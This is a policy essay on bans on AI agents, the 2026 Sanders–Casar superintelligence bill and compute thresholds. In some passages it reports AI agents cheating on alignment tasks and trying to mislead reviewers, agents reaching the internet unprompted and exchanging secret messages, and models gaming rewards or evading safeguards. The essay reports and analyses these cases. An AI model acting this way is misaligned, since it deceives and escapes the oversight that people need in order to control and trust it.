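A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test where 1 is perfect had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. Making no progress on one test would bring that mean to zero, so the agents could not succeed by excelling at a single test. Their best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a goal. The methods also helped on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

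For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

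A ban on AI systems that do AI research would have stopped this study, and drafters would find it hard to word the ban so that it allowed the study. The agents read papers, wrote training code, ran it and compared scores, which is also how people make models more capable. The experiment also tested models on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so that the scoring program could disqualify any method that made a model clearly worse at them. If someone told the agents to raise those scores instead, the same setup could automate capabilities research with few other changes.

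In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Using around 2,400 training examples, it brought Opus's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. Supporters of a ban fear exactly this kind of work, in which an AI system improves a stronger successor, but here it improved the successor's behaviour.

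Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The study also shows how a ban on long-term planning could miss a two-day project if the regulator timed only single sessions. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent relied on a file of notes about what it had already tried.

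Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on an open problem in safety research, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance that the weaker supervision would have lost, at a cost of about $18,000.

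In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith expects that building superintelligence safely may require a huge amount of difficult work, possibly very fast, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it. If the ban worked nearly everywhere, slower human work might be enough, because the hurry comes largely from automated capabilities research, which the ban would also stop. But if some developers ignore the ban, it slows safety research at the laboratories that obey while capabilities research continues elsewhere.

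It is also unclear how much of safety research AI can do reliably. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automation could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues consider their own tasks safer to automate because a benchmark decides whether a fix works, so errors in human judgement matter less. If both groups are right, a ban would mainly slow progress on failures that people already know how to measure. That would be a real loss, but a smaller one than losing automated help with the whole problem.

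### Designing biological molecules

A system that designs medicines has to predict what a molecule will do in the body, and someone who wants a poison can use the same prediction. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the setting in their drug design software that penalised toxic molecules. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Tools that design proteins or DNA instead of small molecules could be open to the same reversal.

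The agents that designed DNA strands to bind to thrombin and myoglobin are a helpful example from 2026. Their entire purpose is to design molecules, so they need that ability. Without them, users could still find such strands as biologists have since 1990, by making a huge random collection, keeping the strands that stick to the target and repeating the process. Biologists found a strand for thrombin this way in 1992. But AI may reach a good design with fewer tests, or find one where random selection fails, so a ban would do the most harm where the older method works badly.

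This ability also has very little to do with whether a system is an agent. A program that has no goals or memory, and proposes one molecule when a user presses a button, may be as useful to a poisoner as an agent that works for months. Cohen's argument is not a reason to restrict such a program, and exempting narrow tools would be a mistake if the exemption covered a tool for designing toxins.

### Can people get the benefits without agents?

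Bengio and colleagues argue that people can get many of the benefits of advanced AI without building systems that pursue goals. Their Scientist AI would explain the world without acting in it. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for their uncertainty, so the system would not rely entirely on one theory that happened to fit the data.

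The plan also tries to keep the system from becoming an agent by accident. Developers would use a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They would train the system to give accurate explanations and probabilities, and would not reward it for what people did with its answers.

Bengio and colleagues think such predictions are enough to design experiments. Suppose two theories of how a drug works are equally likely. Test A has a 60% chance of a positive result under either theory, so its result cannot favor either one. Test B has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second. A positive result on test B would raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 82%, and a negative result would lower it to about 11%. The system can do this calculation, and a pharmacologist can decide to run test B, wait three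 weeks, enter the result and ask again. The drug study might go ahead without a long-term planning agent, but a pharmacologist would have to stay involved throughout.

They also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents and as a tool to help researchers build more intelligent AI more safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was above a limit that people had set.

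That last use would be a problem under a capability rule, because a working Scientist AI would be good at AI research by design. It could probably also predict which inputs crash a program and which molecules bind to a protein, so a law that listed those abilities might ban it. Yet Bengio and Cohen, who both worked on the proposal, had also called for the ban on long-term planning agents. A rule about planning or training on outcomes would fit their reasoning much better than a rule about skills.

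Some critics who like the proposal's general direction think it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves isn't trying to win, but if someone always plays its top-rated move, the person and the program together play to win. Similarly, someone could ask a Scientist AI what code to put in a robot and then install whatever it wrote. Feeding the results back into the system automatically would make the combination even more like an agent.

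The critics expect the line to become harder to maintain as systems become more capable. To predict what people and companies will do over several years, a system has to learn how they get what they want, including by deception. A very good model of the world would also contain theories about the system itself. The system might then apply what it had learned about other agents to its own situation and find ways around the safeguards.

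Defenders accept that people could turn such a system into an agent, but reply that the chess program rates a move the same whatever its user plans to do next, because its standard is accuracy. An agent that wanted a particular result would change its answer to suit the user. This difference is real, but it weakens when a prediction can make itself come true, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Defenders also see agency as a matter of degree. A system is more likely to be a dangerous agent the more its training depends on outcomes, the longer developers track those outcomes, and the more directly it interacts with the world. A model rewarded for a company's share price over several years would be an extreme case.

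If the defenders are right, a Scientist AI is safer than an agent as long as its users don't alter it. A regulator would then need to know how people had connected it to other software as well as how its developer had trained it. The safer system could also cross a compute threshold that the agent stays under, because if agency makes a system more useful, a developer who avoids it might need more compute to reach the same level of skill.

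In *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024), Larks raises a different worry, that systems without goals could make later agents more dangerous. An agent that can consult an excellent planning tool doesn't have to be a good planner itself. This weakens the hope many people had that the first real goal-seeking agents would be clumsy, with about as much influence as an ordinary person who was bad at planning, so that society could learn from their mistakes. Larks compares the situation to a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates until new software arrives that can use it all at once.

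Larks suggests that if people are going to build such agents anyway, it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow it down on planning tools, so that the agents arrive while the tools are still weak. One reader objected that a developer who makes dangerous AI possible can't expect everyone else to stop when that developer does. Another thought the obvious answer was to prohibit goal-maximising agents and make do with language models, and pointed out that no one is cloning people, even though geneticists would presumably like to try.

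Larks's argument depends on a ban on agents eventually failing, because a ban that held completely would leave no agent to misuse the planning tools. If the ban delayed agents for ten years and then failed, the tools would have had ten years to improve, and the first illegal agent could use all of them. Since 2024, developers have turned language models into agents, so planning and agency have improved together and people have had a chance to see agents make mistakes. A ban that stopped work on agents but not on planning tools would bring back the situation Larks described.

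The five features differ in how easily the helpful work could do without them:

| Feature | Possible harm | Helpful use | Available substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over long periods | An agent waits for a good chance to escape control | Drug discovery with MADDIE | Short rounds with a person deciding between them; perhaps a Scientist AI |
| Training on outcomes | A model learns to cheat or to seize its reward | Mathematics with DeepSeek-R1 | Imitation, if someone can supply good enough examples |
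| Finding software flaws | Attackers break into networks | Repairing open-source software with Atlantis | Safer programming languages and fuzzers, for some flaws |
| Automating AI research | Progress outruns safety checks | Correcting misbehaviour in small models with Claude Opus 4.8 | Human researchers, who are slower and cost more |
| Designing biological molecules | Someone designs a toxin or a pathogen | DNA strands that bind to thrombin | Repeated selection from random collections, for some targets |

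## What would the 2026 superintelligence bills forbid?

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid superintelligence, forbid any system that shows even one of six listed precursor traits, and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules for it. These measures differ in scope, so a system not covered by one can still be covered by another.

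In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence "within the UK and beyond", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, drafted the bill. The words "and beyond" matter because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and a ban limited to the UK would leave them free to continue. It is a private members' bill, which is one introduced by an MP outside the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them.

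In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the American bill is also unlikely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and have struggled to agree on much milder rules. Even if it fails, the bill is a useful example because its drafters tried to turn fear of a future system into criminal law that applies to present ones.

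### How the definition of superintelligence changed

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, almost three weeks before they released its text. At first the public had only their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

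The word "match" would have made the ban very broad. OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Anyone who agreed with Brockman could have concluded that the ban, as summarized, covered Astra.

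The bill as introduced has a narrower definition. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. That leaves open which humans a court should compare it with. A model might outscore the average adult on most written tests and still do worse than a specialist in each subject. Hong's results suggest it might also do well on tests but badly at office work. It is therefore doubtful whether today's best models count as superintelligent under this definition.

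A system also counts as superintelligent if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion covers what the sponsors most want to prevent, but prosecutors would find it very hard to use.

### Why the drafters turned to precursor traits

Some campaigners have proposed banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. In a September 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a lawyer objected that a rule defined by an outcome cannot apply until the outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

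As a point of logic, this goes too far. A law can forbid something because of what it might do, as laws on unsafe cars and unstable explosives already do. But while engineers can crash a car to test it, nobody can safely let an AI system try to disempower humanity, and Cohen's argument about tests suggests that a system clever enough to succeed might hide its ability in a safer trial. Prosecutors would have to prove a capability that no one had demonstrated, so in practice the lawyer is probably right that such a rule would seldom work before a disaster.

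The lawyer recommended banning precursors instead, with limits as exact as those governments use for nuclear weapons: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The precursors suggested for AI, only as illustrations, included an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

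The nuclear comparison is inexact because none of the figures is a simple ban on owning more than a certain amount. The plutonium and uranium figures are the amounts from which international inspectors assume someone could make a bomb, and the missile figures come from an export arrangement. Still, they have the advantage that an inspector can weigh or measure the quantities, and there is no comparable unit for deception.

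People who defend looser wording point out that courts routinely deal with vague terms. The lawyer replied that society can absorb a mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not one about a system that could end civilisation. AI companies would also exploit any vagueness in a ban, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law while avoiding most of what they would otherwise owe. The lawyer thought fines would not prevent this, because a rich company can treat them as a business expense. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on fines to enforce its prohibitions, which cover selling, supplying or using a forbidden system but not developing one.

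The Sanders–Casar bill addresses both of those weaknesses by forbidding development as well as deployment and by including possible prison sentences for people who violate it. It also follows the advice to list precursors, but does much less to define them precisely.

### The six traits

Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, examined its text in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. His article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of the six traits:

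- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

When Sanders and Casar first announced the bill, in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they also promised to ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands. That ability would be a natural sixth trait.

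The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, without setting a minimum probability. A larger memory or a cheaper chip could lead to superintelligence, so the bill's scope depends heavily on whether a court would treat the six traits as the complete list or as examples. If they are only examples, developers cannot know which other abilities might be illegal. Defendants could then argue that the law is unconstitutionally vague, and American courts are stricter about vagueness when the penalty is criminal.

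If the list is complete, the phrase "could lead to" might instead help a defendant. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, wins partly by bluffing, which is deceiving humans in the ordinary sense of the words. Nobody expects a poker program to become superintelligent, so its owner could argue that deception is a precursor only in a system that might plausibly lead to something more dangerous. That reading is sensible, but a court would have to adopt it.

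A system needs only one of the traits to be illegal. Schuett's remedy for overbroad rules was to join conditions with "and", so that each new condition spares more systems. The bill joins its conditions with "or", and each new one catches more. Suppose that each of six traits, taken alone, wrongly caught 5% of harmless systems, and that these errors were unrelated. The share caught by at least one trait would be

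1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26%

These numbers are invented, and real errors would overlap, because a general-purpose model that can hack can usually also write persuasive lies. The overlap would lower the total, but it would not help a specialised tool that has only the one trait its job requires.

### Who could go to prison

According to Schlangen, the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a listed trait, and use inside a company would count as deployment. It would apply to many more people than Cohen's proposal, which concentrated on stopping developers from building dangerous agents. The ban on possession could cover a university that had downloaded a model onto its own computers, even if the model was legal at the time. The ban on funding could cover an investor or a charity that gave a research grant. A hospital that uses a model over the internet doesn't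 obviously possess it, but it might be deploying it.

The criminal penalties apply to people who break the law recklessly as well as intentionally. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it. A charity that had no idea its grant would pay for a forbidden system would probably be safe from prosecution. An AI company whose own tests showed that its model could speed up AI research would have a much weaker defense.

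That difference could discourage testing, because a test result could provide evidence for a prosecution. Ball and Ramakrishnan saw the same danger in laws that name a dangerous property. Refusing to test would be a poor defence for a leading laboratory, because everyone in the industry knows what such models can do, but it might work better for a small company with an unusual product. The lawyer on LessWrong wanted to avoid the problem with strict liability, which makes a company responsible whatever it knew or intended. That would remove the reward for ignorance, but it would also hold people liable who had taken every reasonable care.

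Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, Sanders and Casar compared this penalty with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also proposed a "corporate death penalty," which normally means forcing a company to close.

### Four systems under the bill

The table shows how the bill would apply to a frontier coding agent, a security tool for defenders, a protein-design model and a driverless car, assuming none is exempt.

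| System | Ban on superintelligence | Ban on precursor traits | Pause on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier coding agent | Doubtful | Almost certainly covered | Covered |
| Security tool for defenders | Free | Covered if it breaks into computers, doubtful if it only finds flaws | Depends on the model it runs on |
| Protein-design model | Free | Doubtful | Free unless unusually large |
| Driverless car | Free | Free | Free unless it runs on a very large model |

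The pause has the simplest test. Stan reports that, according to a section-by-section summary of the bill, it would apply to systems trained on 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, the figure the EU's AI Act uses. Leading general-purpose models are well above that. The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

#### The coding agent

The case against the coding agent depends mainly on the first trait. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the British AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives these figures and adds that OpenAI's systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

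A defence lawyer would point out that the first trait concerns automating "the process of" AI research, and that doing many tasks within a process is different from running all of it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, distinguishes between delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a process and making progress faster, and warns against mistaking any of these for the next. On a chart that Anthropic published, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. If "automate the process" means that no person is needed, the coding agent doesn't yet qualify.

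But a system also has the trait if it can "greatly accelerate" the research, even with people involved throughout. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, would be strong evidence of this. Schlangen thinks people could still debate whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating it. The ban could also cover the agent on other grounds, since finding and exploiting software flaws is a form of programming, and an agent that edits software can often edit the software that runs it.

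The rest of the bill offers one argument for a narrower reading. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call. These rules would be needed only if some models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations were legal. If skill at programming were enough to make a model illegal, the department would have very few to approve. A court might therefore read the first trait narrowly so that the charters have a purpose.

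The department could also require developers to remove the forbidden abilities before it approves a system. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". Removing them would be hard here without making the agent much worse at its ordinary work. The agents that Chen and colleagues used did AI research largely by writing and running code, and a company that makes accounting software wants the same skills.

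#### The security tool

Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report how they did it, and some now use AI agents for this. Such an agent can hack into computers, so the bill would cover it even though the company that owns it is also its target.

Atlantis, the winner of DARPA's contest, is a harder case. The inputs it supplies to prove a flaw is real can be the start of an attack, but crashing a program doesn't by itself let anyone into a computer. The bill's sponsors said when announcing it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Atlantis may be legal if the trait requires the ability to do all of that, but it is illegal if being able to produce the first part of an attack is enough.

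Atlantis would have trouble in either case because it depends on other companies' large language models for much of its reasoning, and it would lose that part if those models became illegal. Even if the university laboratory's drug study involved no hacking, weapons or AI research, the laboratory would also have to stop if its agent ran on a general-purpose model that could do those things. A ban on one such model can affect thousands of harmless products that use it. Some could switch to an older or weaker model, though how much they would lose by switching would depend on the product.

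#### The protein-design model

A protein-design model doesn't beat people in most domains, and such models usually take far fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Neither the ban on superintelligence nor the pause would apply to it. The bills could still forbid it if it can "uplift" the design of a biological or chemical weapon.

In AI safety research, uplift usually means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. If the bill uses the word this way, a regulator would compare someone using the model with someone using textbooks and older software, and a model that only repeats known methods would provide little uplift. If any help counts, almost every good model would be covered, because some toxins are proteins and a tool that predicts protein stability can do so for toxins too. A helpful tool may need little change to become dangerous, as when the drug design software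 proposed VX after its owners reversed one setting.

The sponsors' evidence suggests that the bills should be read broadly. In the press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the use of AI to create new viruses to show that AI could help develop bioweapons. But some viruses are useful. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Whether a person wanted the model banned would depend on whether they saw that work mainly as a step towards bioweapons or as medicine.

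Unlike the makers of coding agents, developers of these models can train them without data on viruses that infect people. This makes the models worse at dangerous work but preserves most of their value for designing medicines. Leaving out the data wouldn't help if the law also covered models that someone could easily modify, as the one-page summary did for superintelligence, because a user could train the missing knowledge back in.

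#### The driverless car

A driverless car may drive better than a person, but driving is one task. The car doesn't research AI, break into computers or design weapons, and driving doesn't require it to deceive anyone. Its software changes when engineers send an update, so it doesn't modify its own functions in the ordinary sense. The bill wouldn't forbid the car, even though it can operate for hours without a driver and can kill people. Existing vehicle safety rules already address that danger.

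The only unclear case is a company that builds driving software on top of a very large language model. If the operations used to train that model count towards the total, the pause could stop the company's work on the next version of the car.

### Does the bill ban the AI that people already use?

Schlangen argues that the bill would forbid existing AI models. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they announced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as forbidden traits. If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw products that the leading laboratories already sell. Schlangen objects to punishing people for what a system might lead to when it has done no harm.

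His reading of the first trait fits both the text and the evidence about coding agents, though a court would give the words of the law more weight than a press release, and politicians sometimes exaggerate what a technology can do. Supporters could agree that the bill covers current models and say that this is its purpose. Casar said in September that companies had already built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should immediately ban systems that were too powerful to control. The sponsors pointed to OpenAI's July incident. By their account, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

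Other supporters seem to have future systems in mind. Sanders objected to letting companies make their products "even more advanced", which is a reason to pause development, but not to withdraw existing products. Cappelletti reported that two AI company employees who endorsed the bill also spoke about superintelligence. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought it could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thought banning its development would help for the foreseeable future. Someone can agree with both and still want to keep today's coding agents.

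Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. He was right about the pause, which applies only above the compute threshold, so work on a small protein-design model could continue. But the ban on precursor traits has no such limit in the accounts of Schlangen and Roll Call, so the model might still be illegal. If the sponsors want to protect medical research, they would have to protect it from that ban too.

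The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the proposal on the day it was announced. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, and said that the country certainly needed an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. He opposed a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone. He wrote before the bill's text came out, so his essay doesn't cover the precursor traits or the narrower definition, but the introduced bill still bans superintelligence permanently, whether or not other countries do the same.

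A later Congress can repeal even a permanent ban, but opponents would have to persuade it to do so, even if researchers had learned how to make such systems safe. A temporary ban would expire unless supporters persuaded Congress to renew it. Cohen also wanted a ban, but he expected to relax it as the science improved.

The objection to acting alone is harder to answer. If other countries continued developing superintelligence, the United States might lose the benefits of advanced AI and still face most of the danger. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. President Trump showed little interest in such an agreement that month. He told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and called superintelligence a race the United States had to win. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the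 advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

Casar answered the demand that a treaty come first by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding law, but it doesn't show that a country should stop while its rivals continue. Supporters have a better reply if the main danger is a company losing control of its own system, because stopping American companies would then remove some of the danger whatever China did, particularly while American companies are ahead. How much depends on how far behind their rivals are and whether those rivals would also slow down.

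### A narrower ban on self-improvement

By November, Casar was talking about a smaller bill. He posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might even win Republican support. The existing bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

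Some people who doubt that superintelligence is close support a narrower target for regulation, fully autonomous self-improvement. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research even after AI can do every task that someone knows how to specify, because the work between the tasks is hard to formalise. He considers the bottleneck useful because it gives people enough opportunities to understand what the systems are doing and to step in. Fully autonomous self-improvement could remove those opportunities, so he thinks regulating it is more important and more practical than regulating superintelligence or setting a compute threshold.

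His proposal would treat the coding agent very differently than the September bill would. A programmer could use the agent to write most of a training program, as long as people still made decisions at enough points in the research. A company would break the rule only if it let the whole cycle run without people. Because the rule would depend on how a company chose to use the model, the same model could be legal at one company and illegal at another.

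Drafters would still have to define that arrangement. When asked on the podcast how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. If the skinny bill copied the first precursor trait, it would cover the same coding agents as before. If it followed Narayanan, inspectors would have to find out who makes the decisions inside an AI laboratory, and an employee who approves every proposal without reading it would appear in the records to be in control.

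## Do compute and autonomy thresholds separate the two groups better?

A compute threshold is easier to apply than a test of whether an AI system "greatly accelerates" research, which lawyers could argue about for years. A developer can find out whether a model passes the threshold with a simple calculation, often before training starts. But compute measures only how much training a model had, and a helpful model may need as much as a dangerous one. Two proposals from 2025 address agents more directly. One limits how much an agent may do before a person steps in, and the other limits how independently and persistently it pursues its goals.

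### How to calculate training compute

A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about six operations for every parameter in the model, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For the standard kind of language model, this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a model has 120 billion parameters and trains on 14 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

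6 × (120 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is just over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer had stopped training at 13 trillion tokens, the total would have been about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the threshold, and users would probably not have noticed the difference. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, think lawmakers can accept a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour instead of 66 is also somewhat arbitrary, but governments still set speed limits.

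Whether a model this close to the threshold crosses it depends on what compute the developer has to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include later training as well as the first large run. If the 13-trillion-token model had another 10% of training afterwards, it would cross the threshold. The guidelines also include compute used to generate private training data, even data that the developer throws away. Developers may report an estimate they believe is accurate within 30%, so an honest report of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> would be acceptable even if the true figure turned out to be 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

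Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the first large training run. In 2024, later training usually added about 1% to the total, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a nuisance. That advice is outdated because developers now use much more reinforcement learning after the first run.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This method helps regulators because a company that rents out the chips can confirm the figures without seeing the model.

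### What the law requires above each threshold

The EU has two compute thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the developer also has the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this second threshold, which can be before training ends.

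The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as built on the same template, though some details differ.

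| Law | Compute threshold | What it triggers | Extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup>, as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | None |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety framework |
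| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The reporting deadlines come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which adds that in Illinois a developer has only 24 hours to report an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

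The revenue tests reduce the burden on small developers but don't remove it. In California, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still have to report a serious incident, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. Its model could be just as dangerous as a large company's. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford the paperwork, so the tests lower the cost of compliance but don't help identify dangerous models.

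None of these laws would burden the university laboratory's drug study much. Their duties apply to whoever trains a model, and the laboratory only uses one. Even if the laboratory adapted the invented model for its own research, the EU would generally treat it as a developer only when the adaptation used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That would take roughly 18,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed for a week.

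For the same reason, compute thresholds do little to regulate how people use agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) found that the AI Act covers most agents as AI systems but does not automatically class them as high-risk, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or works in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the justice system. Otherwise, the main extra duties fall on the developer of the underlying model, who may know nothing about the accounts, tools and instructions a customer gives the agent.

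### Large models that pose little danger

A compute threshold alone would cover an enormous weather model. The EU avoids this by also asking whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission gives three examples of models that each took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train: a chess program, a weather model and a speech transcriber. All three are over the lower threshold but outside the rules, because they can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that only designs proteins would probably be outside them too.

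General-purpose models are harder to separate. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives nearly 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The EU presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, but the American state laws do not cover it. The American result looks more sensible for this model, because by late 2026 it was far behind the best models and people had been using it freely for two years.

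Its developer could ask the Commission for the same result, rebutting the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. That standard rises as AI improves, so developers of older models should find this easier to show. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission also won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it thinks such a model still poses a risk that someone has to keep managing. A critic would say the rules wrongly catch a useful model with good safeguards, while the Commission would say the rules are there to make sure those safeguards stay in place.

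Raising the threshold would be simpler. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany pushed for this in 2025 to reduce the burden on local companies, and that experts including Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens more models were about to pass the threshold.

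A legislature can also set a separate threshold for one dangerous field. The US order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it lowered the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold made sense because a specialised model can become very good at biology with a small fraction of the compute that a chatbot needs.

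The order's biological threshold would also have covered helpful research. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same formula, that is about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 22 times the threshold. The developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for weapons. A count of operations would not reflect that choice. The order would only have required a report, and President Trump revoked it a month before Evo 2 came out, so the question never arose. A ban with the same threshold would have stopped the project.

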